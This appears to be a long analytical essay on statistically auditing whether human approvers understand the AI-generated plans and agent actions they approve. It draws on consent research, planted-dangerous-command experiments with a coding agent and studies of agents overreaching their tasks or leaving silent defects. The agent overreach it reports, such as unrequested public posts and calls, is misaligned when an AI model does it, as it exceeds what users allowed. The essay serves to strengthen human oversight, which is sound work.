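People overrate their understanding of how things work, so asking approvers whether they understood a plan may not be a reliable substitute for a deep audit, though it would be far easier. Psychologists call this effect the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

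More recent studies also find that self-ratings are a weak guide to understanding. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a medical procedure and eight questions about it. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only 0.35 with their scores. In the programming experiment, 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to code they had written themselves and code they had produced with an AI model, although on average they found more faults in their own code.

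Doctors and nurses can check a patient's understanding with *teach-back*, in which the patient repeats the information in their own words, but they use it less than they should. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions, and only 35% used teach-back. The same paper cites an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, nearly 83% of which contained no check of understanding. A review of surgical consent, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, reports that interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, seem to improve patients' comprehension more than other methods.

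However, teach-back is mainly a way of teaching, in which the doctor corrects whatever the patient gets wrong and asks again. An assessor who did that would measure what the approver learned during the audit, so any correction has to wait until both assessors have finished scoring.

An audit's verdict also depends on the type of question. Xu and colleagues put the UBACC questions to 130 older people with cognitive impairment. When asked whether they had to take part if they did not want to, 96% answered correctly, but only 53% described some of the risks when asked to. A person can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, so an audit made up of such questions would clear many approvers who had not read the plan.

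### Forgetting, later study and fresh reasoning

An approval is uncomprehended if the approver didn't understand the plan when approving it, but the audit comes afterwards. Someone who understood the plan in January may have forgotten it by March and fail the audit, while someone who approved it without understanding it may pass easily after supervising the migration in February.

Auditing soon after approval helps with both problems. If the organisation samples approvals every day instead of at the end of the quarter, it can hold most audits within a day or two, often before anyone has carried out the plan.

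Showing the approver the plan again during the audit would also reduce forgetting, but it creates a different error, because a skilled person can work out the answers on the spot. Oertel and colleagues measured how well people can do this by planting faults in three pieces of code and asking each programmer to find them. Even in code they had never seen, the programmers found 66.9% of the faults on average, compared with 80% in code they had produced with an AI model and 88.5% in code they had written.

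Time separated the groups better. Participants took an average of 37 seconds per fault in their own code and 109 seconds in the unfamiliar code. They said that remembering the original helped them spot 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. A deep audit could use this by asking the approver to explain the plan from memory, then returning the plan and asking for the prediction. Assessors can then see whether the approver knows where to look.

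### The pass mark

Experts disagree about how much understanding is enough. The usual pass mark for the UBACC is 14.5, but *SUCCEED Africa*, the protocol for a study of people with psychosis, uses 12 with an adapted version and tells researchers to seek a second opinion, if necessary, on people who score above that. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent* notes that it is unclear how to turn scores on such instruments into a verdict of capable or incapable, and uses the judgement of three experts as its criterion. Tănase and colleagues had no validated pass mark for their questionnaire.

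An organisation will have to choose and justify its own pass mark. A higher mark catches more people who did not understand the plan, but fails more who did. It can also amount to a stricter definition of understanding, which would raise the rubber-stamping rate even if nobody behaved differently. To compare quarters, the organisation therefore has to keep the mark the same, and above all nobody should adjust it after seeing the scores.

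A pass mark also discards information. An approver who scored six out of ten and one who scored zero both count as failures, though the first may need only a reminder about irreversible steps. This matters most when an organisation wants to know whether training has worked. If scores follow a bell curve, detecting a small shift takes at least 57% more audits with pass rates than with average scores, and about four and a half times as many if only 5% of approvers fail. The organisation should keep the scores for measuring training and use the verdicts for the bound, which requires a count of failures.

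### Whether understanding is the right thing to measure

A manager might object that comprehension doesn't matter, because approval exists to stop bad plans. An approver can understand a plan and still miss its faults, or may reject it without understanding it because the price looks wrong. On this view, the organisation should submit some plans with *planted defects*, faults inserted on purpose, and count how many are approved.

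The objection is right about the purpose of approval, and planted defects may be all the testing an organisation needs for plans that are easy to reverse. But they test only whether approvers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and approvers can learn to look for those and nothing else. The organisation's record of real bad plans cannot show whether approvers catch other kinds, because such plans may be rare and some will have gone unnoticed.

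Approvers also have work to do after they approve. If the migration stalls halfway through, someone has to know whether the old database still exists and whether it is safe to go back. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied 621 diary entries by 207 students who could use AI tools in a software project. Some accepted code that worked at first and discovered how little of it they understood only when they had to change it. Ahmad argues that gaps in understanding can build up even while the code is good and passes its tests. The students were beginners reporting on themselves, but an approver who never understood a plan could also appear to do the job well until something goes wrong.

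### The audit as an imperfect test

Vets have a similar problem when they have to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease, because a test can miss an infected animal or flag a healthy one. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, trace about four decades of work, from early methods that assumed a perfect test to later ones that allowed for errors. Before sampling, vets fix what counts as a case, the population, the period and the *design prevalence*, which is the infection rate the survey has to rule out. An organisation auditing approvals fixes the equivalents: the standard of comprehension, the 2,000 approvals, the quarter and the tolerable rate.

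The *sensitivity* of a deep audit is the probability that it fails an approval given without understanding. Its *specificity* is the probability that it clears an approval that the approver understood. A report on deep audits should state both figures and document how they were estimated. OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the international animal health code, sets the same expectation for the test used in a survey.

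Failures come from two groups of approvals. A share *p* is uncomprehended, and the audit fails these with a probability equal to its sensitivity. The approvers understood the remaining 1 − *p*, and the audit wrongly fails these with a probability of 1 − specificity. The expected failure rate, *f*, is therefore

*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives

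*f* = *p*(sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way.

Suppose 200 deep audits with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 produce 24 failures, a rate of 12%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%. About 15 of the 24 failures would be real and nine false. The audits would also have missed about four approvals given without understanding.

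When audits find few failures, the corrected share can be negative, which is impossible. One failure in 60 audits is a rate of 1.7%, and the corrected estimate is −4.4%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates do not fit the observed rate. Chance could explain the mismatch, because 60 audits with a specificity of 0.95 would produce at most one failure 19% of the time even if every approver had understood. The specificity may also be higher than the organisation thinks. In either case, the sensible estimate is zero, with an upper bound well above it.

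If sensitivity and specificity add up to one, the denominator is zero and the audit provides no information. For example, an assessor who clears everybody has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, yet 95% of that assessor's verdicts would be correct at a rubber-stamping rate of 5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI models that grade other models' answers. It is a reason never to describe an audit by its overall accuracy.

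### When audits miss uncomprehended approvals

Take a sensitivity of 0.8 and perfect specificity. At a rubber-stamping rate of 5%, each audit now has a 4% chance of producing a failure instead of 5%, so the all-clean rule becomes

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 73.4,

and the organisation needs 74 clean audits instead of 59. If it stopped at 59, a set with a 5% rate would pass 9% of the time, and its real confidence would be 91%.

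| Sensitivity | Clean audits needed for a 5% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 74 |
| 0.7 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 119 |

Disease surveys make the same adjustment. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* describes a survey that had to rule out a 1% rate of infection with this tapeworm in a population of 380,000 animals. A perfect test would have required 299 samples. The actual test had an estimated sensitivity of 0.78, which raised the requirement to 383. The reviewers were unsure of that estimate, so they also tried 0.76, which gave 393. The survey had collected 696 samples, enough in either case. The adjustment disappears when the test is nearly perfect. A swine fever survey in *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* used a test with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity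 of 0.999. It needed 29 negative samples to rule out a 10% rate, the same number as with a perfect test.

Moderate losses of sensitivity are therefore tolerable. A sensitivity of 0.8 requires 15 more days of expert work, provided the organisation knows the figure.

### When audits fail people who understood

False failures do much more damage to an audit plan that allows none. Suppose that every one of the 2,000 approvers' decisions was based on a proper understanding of the plan, and that the audit's specificity is 0.95, so each audit has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 are clean is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so a faultless organisation would fail about 19 times out of 20. Even with a specificity of 0.99, it would fail 45% of the time.

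A single failed audit would also be too little evidence to justify disciplining the person who gave the approval. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the share of positive results that are correct. For deep audits it is *p* × sensitivity / *f*, where *p* is the true rate of approvals given without understanding and *f* is the share of audits that fail. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.95 and a true rate of 5%, the share of failed audits that are correct is 0.04 / 0.0875, or 46%. At a true rate of 1% it is 14%.

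An organisation could respond by allowing more failures. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a method by Angus Cameron and Chris Baldock that finds a sample size and a maximum number of positive results for a test that can give false positives and false negatives. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the expected failure rate is 5% if every approver understood and 8.75% if the share who didn't is at the tolerable rate of 5%, and these failure rates are hard to tell apart. A plan with 400 audits that allows up to 25 failures would pass a faultless organisation 89% of the time and one at the tolerable rate about 4% of the time.

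Such a plan is also dangerous if the specificity is wrong. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a parasite of pigs and people, calculates how many positives to allow among 500 tests while ruling out a 1% infection rate. The number is fewer than eight for one test and fewer than 15 for a less specific test with the same assumed sensitivity. The paper warns that anyone who underestimates a test's specificity will set the limit too high and may declare an infected region free of the parasite, because they will dismiss real cases as false positives.

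Counting every failure as real keeps the upper bound valid whatever the specificity, though the bound will often be higher than necessary. Assuming perfect sensitivity, however, makes the bound too low.

Errors in the verdicts also make the rate harder to estimate. If every verdict is correct, estimating a 5% rate to within 2.5 percentage points in a large set takes 292 audits. When verdicts contain errors, the Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts the false-failure rate from the observed failure rate and divides the result by 0.75, which magnifies the random error. The variance contributed by each audit roughly triples, from 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, to 0.0875 × 0.9125 / 0.75², or 0.142, so the same precision takes 873 audits. Even auditing all 2,000 approvals would leave a margin of about 1.3 points on each side, because the verdicts would still contain random errors.

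### Auditing each failure again

Disease surveys usually treat specificity as perfect. Meletis and colleagues explain that this is because, when an infection is absent or rare, vets investigate every positive result until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false. An organisation can do this too, by re-auditing every approver who fails, with new questions and different assessors, and counting a failure only if the approver fails both audits.

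If the errors in the two audits were independent, counting a failure only when a second audit confirmed it would raise the specificity from 0.95 to 0.9975, because only one in 400 people who understood would fail both. It would also reduce the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.64, because the second audit would clear some people whom the first had rightly failed. *Validation of Diagnostic Assays for Infectious Diseases of Terrestrial Animals* (2023), a chapter published by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly the OIE), describes the same trade-off for any pair of tests used in this way. The organisation auditing its approvers would then need 93 approvals without a confirmed failure, and would have to repeat the audit for about five of them if all its approvers understood their plans.

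| Sensitivity and specificity | Plan | Chance that a faultless organisation passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 59 audits, no failures | 100% |
| 0.8 and 1 | 74 audits, no failures | 100% |
| 0.8 and 0.95 | 400 audits, up to 25 failures | 89% |
| 0.8 and 0.95, with a second audit after each failure | 93 audits, no confirmed failures | 79% |

All four plans pass an organisation at the 5% limit no more than 5% of the time. Compared with the 400-audit plan, the second audits save about 300 days of work but somewhat reduce the chance of passing.

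The two audits' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone who understands plans but explains them badly may fail both, and WOAH warns that combining tests helps less when they share a weakness. The second audit should therefore include a different way of answering, such as marking the irreversible steps on a diagram. It should also follow immediately, because an approver who fails the first could read the plan before the second.

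### Measuring the error rates

The figures of 0.8 and 0.95 are illustrations. To find its own, an organisation has to audit people whose understanding it already knows. It could give one group a plan, plenty of time and a rehearsal on a test system, and show another group only a one-paragraph summary. Assessors who did not know which group each person was in would then conduct deep audits of both groups. The share of the summary group that fails estimates the audit's sensitivity, and the share of the other group that passes estimates its specificity. WOAH prescribes this method for animal tests, using samples from animals known to be infected or uninfected.

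The groups do not perfectly represent people who understand a plan and people who do not. Some people may study a plan for hours and still not understand it, so the audit would be right to fail them, and the measured specificity would be too low. The mismatch in the other group is probably worse. Real approvers who do not understand a plan have often skimmed half of it, and they are harder to detect than people who have seen one paragraph. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the bound too low. WOAH has a similar concern about animals that researchers infect on purpose, which may not resemble naturally infected ones, and accepts results from them only as preliminary. A third group, whose members skim the full plan for two minutes, would give a more realistic estimate of sensitivity.

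The experiment by Oertel and colleagues resembles such a calibration and shows how much an audit's design matters. If an audit consisted only of finding one planted fault, people who had never seen the code would fail it 33% of the time (its sensitivity), and people who wrote the code would pass it 88.5% of the time (its specificity). With those error rates, estimating a 5% rate would take about 50 times as many audits as it would with perfect verdicts. An audit needs several different questions to separate the two groups well.

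It also needs to be tested on the kind of people it will be used to assess. Xu and colleagues found that answers to the UBACC questions had low consistency among older people with cognitive impairment, with a reliability score of 0.30, compared with 0.77 in an earlier study of patients with schizophrenia. Similarly, error rates measured on software engineers may not apply to purchasing staff.

Calibration takes many expert days. According to WOAH's table, estimating a specificity of about 95% takes 73 known negatives for a margin of five percentage points and 456 for a margin of two. For a sensitivity of about 80%, the usual formula gives 246 known positives for a margin of five points. At one expert day per case, even the five-point margins would take 319 days in total, though the results can be used for several quarters if the audit does not change. WOAH also rules out counting repeated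 results from one animal as separate observations. If the same rule applied to people, the organisation's 40 approvers could supply at most 40 known positives and 40 known negatives.

### How uncertain error rates widen the bound

Small calibration groups leave the error rates uncertain, and this uncertainty carries over to the rubber-stamping rate. If *n* is the number of audits, *m* the number of calibration audits of people who saw only a summary and *r* the number of people who studied the plan, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

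[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/*m* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/*r*] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

More audits shrink only the first term. Choi and colleagues stress that no number of further verdicts can remove the uncertainty from calibration.

In the example of 200 audits with 24 failures, the corrected estimate was 9.3%. If the organisation knew the error rates exactly, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 14%. If it had estimated them from 40 people in each group, the bound would be about 18%, and even an unlimited number of audits would reduce it only to 16%. These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly for that reason. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge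 Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjusted version that adds one success and one failure to each calibration group. It gives an upper bound of 17% and a lower bound of zero, so 24 failures in 200 audits would not prove that any rubber-stamping had taken place.

The same thing happened in a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of people tested positive, and the test's measured false-positive rate was 0.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that the true rate could plausibly have been 0%, because the false-positive rate could have been higher than measured. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) uses a different method on the same survey and also finds that zero becomes one of the most likely values, which greatly widens the range of plausible rates.

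At low rates, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the specificity, which researchers had measured on only 32 women without HIV.

An organisation that expects a low rate should therefore calibrate mainly on people who have studied their plans. Choi and colleagues derive the best split between people who studied the plan and people who saw only a summary. For a 5% rate, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, it is about ten to one. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten people in each group and using their results to decide how to divide the rest.

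Even the best split may not be enough for a 5% limit. If the true rubber-stamping rate were zero, the specificity 0.95 and the number of audits unlimited, the organisation would typically still need calibration results from more than 90 people who had studied their plans to bring the corrected upper bound below 5%. It has only 40 approvers, so auditing each failure again is a more practical way to deal with false failures than subtracting an estimate of them.

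## What existing studies suggest about the rate to plan for

An organisation has to guess its rubber-stamping rate before it can choose a sample size. If the true rate is about 1%, a plan that allows up to three failures in 153 audits will probably show that the rate is under 5%. If the true rate is 40%, the same audits will almost certainly find more than three failures, and a few dozen would reveal the problem just as clearly.

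Together, the studies described here suggest planning for a rate between 20% and 60%. They measured related things, such as whether people block a dangerous command, find a fault in an agent's work or can explain a document they have signed. The best basis for the guess would be a study that drew approved AI-written plans at random and gave each approver a deep audit, but none of these studies did so, and there may be no published study that did.

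### An experiment with dangerous commands

The largest of these studies concerns single commands. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed.

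The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of the 143 the testers blocked.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for making auto mode the default in a product it sells. A low human score helps that argument, though the count may well be accurate. The test setting could also have raised or lowered the score. Testers whose own projects were not at risk may have been less careful than developers at work, but people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care.

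According to the same article, in ordinary use users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 3% covers only the prompts that users see, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

The figure for plans is more relevant here, and it is encouraging because people who refuse two plans in five are at least reacting to them. But an approval rate alone does not determine the rubber-stamping rate. If 39% of the plans were unsuitable and users understood every plan, an approval rate of 61% would mean no rubber-stamping. If half the plans were unsuitable, the same rate would mean that 36% of approvals came from users who did not understand the plan. Users of Claude Code also know what they asked for, whereas an approver in a large organisation may be reading a plan for somebody else's project.

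### Why a catch rate is not a comprehension rate

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, but the share of their approvals given without understanding may differ. The two figures would match only if everyone who understood the command blocked it and nobody else did.

Let *d* be the probability that a person who understands what is on the screen blocks a planted defect. Let *g* be the probability that a person who does not understand it blocks it anyway, by luck or out of general suspicion. The people who block the defect come from both groups, so

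catch rate = (1 − *p*)*d* + *pg*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*d* − catch rate) / (*d* − *g*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with the planted defect as the test. The test should fail people who do not understand, so its sensitivity is 1 − *g* and its specificity is *d*.

The experiment measured neither *d* nor *g*. A small value of *g* is plausible, because users reject only 3% of ordinary prompts and somebody who is not reading has little reason to reject a dangerous one more often. With *g* at 0.02, the formula gives these values of *p*:

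| *d* | All testers (13.6% blocked) | Early in a session (17%) | After 50 or more prompts (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 46% | 89% |

If *d* were as low as 0.15, the overall figure would be 11%. More testers would not narrow this range, because with 1,053 of them the random error in the catch rate is only about two percentage points, which moves *p* by less than three points when *d* is 0.8.

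A low *d* is possible even for an obviously dangerous command. A tester might see that a command deletes a directory and approve it because everything in a test environment is disposable. The decline during a session is also ambiguous. Testers may have stopped reading the prompts, which would raise *p*, or kept reading but stopped objecting, which would lower *d*. If *p* stayed at 59% throughout, a fall in *d* from 0.39 to 0.09 would explain the whole decline.

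The formula also counts decisions rather than approvals. The difference is negligible for permission prompts, because users approve nearly all of them, but it could be large for plans. If people approved 61% of plans, and 30% of their decisions were approvals given without understanding the plan, then 49% of approvals would be rubber stamps.

An organisation could run its own version of the experiment by slipping one faulty plan into each of its 40 approvers' queues, with a safeguard so that nobody carries it out. Suppose 20 of the 40 stop the plan. If *d* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.02, the estimate of *p* is 38%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. The organisation would first have to measure *d* and *g* with calibration groups like those for deep audits, and measure them again for every new defect, because some faults are much easier to spot than others.

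### How much depends on the defect

A person who blocks one kind of unwanted action may approve another. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown, so they caught 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

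However, the rate varied between actions. Of these 34 people, 79% stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Many participants probably understood the call and were happy for the assistant to make it. A defect that some approvers would welcome has a low *d* and reveals little about their understanding.

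Seeing fewer prompts did not obviously make people more careful. Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they were asked about.

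Faults in code produce an equally wide range. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of two rounds included one correct result, one visible failure and one silent defect. The silent defects passed the checks that participants had to run before handing over the code, though participants were told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

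Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share fixed ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the billing program, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

The study also gives a rough idea of *d*. In 40 of the 71 cases, participants checked a risk related to the task's requirements instead of just rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They fixed 26 of those 40 defects (65%), but only two of the other 31 (6%). This suggests that people who engage properly with the work still miss many defects, although checking a relevant risk is not the same as understanding. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

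Planted defects can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure is tentative because it comes from only six people. Still, an organisation that tells approvers about each planted defect may be measuring a brief rise in vigilance.

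Showing people how an agent reached its answer does not reliably help them find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a record of its steps.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

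In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

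In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the original. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but the results imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

These participants were checking completed work, while an approver judges a plan before anyone carries it out. Someone who followed all the steps, found them sensible and missed a wrong ticket price may well have understood the plan, so counting every missed error as an approval without understanding would overestimate *p*.

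### What people say and how they score

Tests of comprehension avoid this problem, but they require a pass mark. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers found an average of 80% of the four faults planted in their AI-assisted code. Even with a pass mark of three faults, that average is compatible with different rubber-stamping rates. If every programmer found three or four, all of them would pass and *p* would be zero. If a fifth found none and the rest found all four, *p* would be 20%. The interviews give a slightly more direct clue to *p*, since ten of 33 programmers said they had checked the AI-assisted code only superficially.

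Twenty-seven of the 33 participants rated their understanding of the AI-assisted code at four or five out of five. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault found, so the ratings could help rank approvers, but they cannot show how many would pass a deep audit.

Survey answers are similarly favourable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24% claimed partial understanding and 1% claimed none. In the interviews, where people had to describe their understanding in their own words, almost half described it as partial or absent. The researchers caution that people usually overestimate their understanding of a subject.

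The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. Sixty-three percent of respondents said they had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, so more than a third of the sample must have reported both full understanding and such doubts. Among the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. The survey did not test anyone's understanding of a particular request. The 73% therefore cannot be used as a comprehension rate, and subtracting it from 100% would not give *p*.

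Careful people may also be careful about only part of their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or connecting to the internet, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since the share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among developers who had not.

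These percentages are shares of people, not of approvals, so they can't be used directly as the rubber-stamping rate, *p*. In the invented organisation, 64% of the 40 approvers would be about 26 people. If each of them failed to understand two of their 50 plans and the other approvers understood all of theirs, *p* would be 2.6%. If each failed to understand 25, it would be 33%.

### People who had signed consent forms

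Medical researchers have tested for decades whether people understand what they agree to when they sign a form. People who join a clinical trial normally sign a consent form after someone explains the trial to them. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies in which researchers questioned trial participants, or the parents and guardians of children in trials, about what they had agreed to.

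| What the person had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| That they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| That chance would decide their treatment | 52.1% |

The results varied widely between studies, and understanding had not measurably improved in 30 years. People did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They were also less likely to name a risk if researchers questioned them later. Some researchers waited months or years, so part of the apparent lack of understanding must be forgetting.

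A standard for approving plans would usually require understanding several things, such as what the plan does, how it could fail and how to undo it. The closest items in the table are knowing the study's purpose, naming a risk and knowing about the right to withdraw. If the same people tended to know all three, the share who met the standard could be as high as 54.9%. If knowledge of each were independent of the others, the share would be 0.696 × 0.549 × 0.758, or 29%. The share of signatures given without adequate understanding would then be between 45% and 71%. *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review from 2021, likewise concludes that only a small minority of patients clearly understood everything they had agreed to.

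Approvers should understand what they agree to better than patients do. They are often specialists, they are not ill or frightened, and understanding plans is part of their job. But they may see 50 plans in a quarter, whereas a patient usually considers one trial at a time.

### The audit of 29 surveillance applications

Expert sign-off can fail too. The FBI needs permission from a special US court for certain kinds of secret surveillance, and the court hears only the government's side. To keep its applications accurate, the FBI requires an agent to collect a supporting document for each factual statement. A supervisor must then sign a form confirming that they have reviewed the file and that it supports each statement.

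In 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general and his staff visited eight FBI field offices and examined 29 surveillance applications chosen from more than 700 (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI could not produce the original files for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not cover, with an average of about 20 such problems per application.

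The memorandum describes the 29 applications as "judgmentally selected", meaning that the auditors chose them themselves. The results therefore prove only that at least 29 of the 700 applications, or about 4%, had problems. If the auditors had drawn the sample at random, the same result would show with 95% confidence that more than 90% of the 700 had a problem. That bound is calculated from the probability that a random draw would produce such a bad sample. When people choose the cases, the probability depends on how they chose, and nobody can calculate it.

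Missing files made up 14% of the sample of 29 applications. If the sample had been random, that result would have put the overall rate above about 5%. The FBI later inventoried more than 7,000 applications. At least 183 of them, about 2.6%, had files that were missing, destroyed or incomplete, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The inventory covered more offices and slightly different years, so the true rates may have differed, but the 29 applications would have been a poor guide to the overall rate.

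Other evidence does suggest that unsupported statements were common. Horowitz's staff also read reports of earlier accuracy checks on 42 applications from the same offices, and 39 had problems, even though the offices had known in advance which applications the checkers would examine and had time to gather documents.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the standard. After the memorandum, the Justice Department told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four of them material. All 29 applications therefore failed the requirement of a complete supporting file, while at most four (14%) contained a material error. The auditors did not test what the supervisors had understood, but they found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thoroughly supervisors had reviewed them, so the signatures did not prove a careful check.

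### Values to use for planning

For an organisation without its own audit results, 20%, 40% and 60% are reasonable low, middle and high values. They are judgements based on indirect evidence, and none is a confidence limit.

The low value suits an organisation whose approvers are specialists with few plans and enough time to read them. It is close to the 21% of practitioners who admit to approving requests by default and the 27% who do not claim full understanding of their agents. Planning for a lower value would mean assuming that approvers do better in a test than practitioners say they do in a survey.

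The middle value is slightly below the 45% of trial participants who could not name a single risk. The high value is close to the 59% that Anthropic's experiment implies if *d* is 0.3, and within the 45% to 71% range for a three-part standard of consent. The high value suits approvers who see a long series of plans, or a strict standard of comprehension. The true rate could be higher, as the 85% figure for *d* = 0.8 shows, but that figure comes from single commands in long sessions, and users refuse plans about 13 times as often as commands.

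With rates this high, the first job is to find out whether there is a serious problem, and 28 deep audits are enough for that. If four or more fail and every verdict is correct, the organisation can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is above 5%. The table also shows the effect of the previous section's error rates, where a failure counts only if a second audit confirms it.

| Planning value | Chance that 28 audits show a rate above 5%, with perfect verdicts | With a second audit after each failure | Audits to estimate the rate within 10 points, with perfect verdicts |
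|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 50% | 60 |
| 40% | over 99% | 95% | 89 |
| 60% | over 99% | over 99% | 89 |

Without the second audits, the same error rates would produce four or more failures about 23% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5%, so the organisation would too often announce a problem it had not proved.

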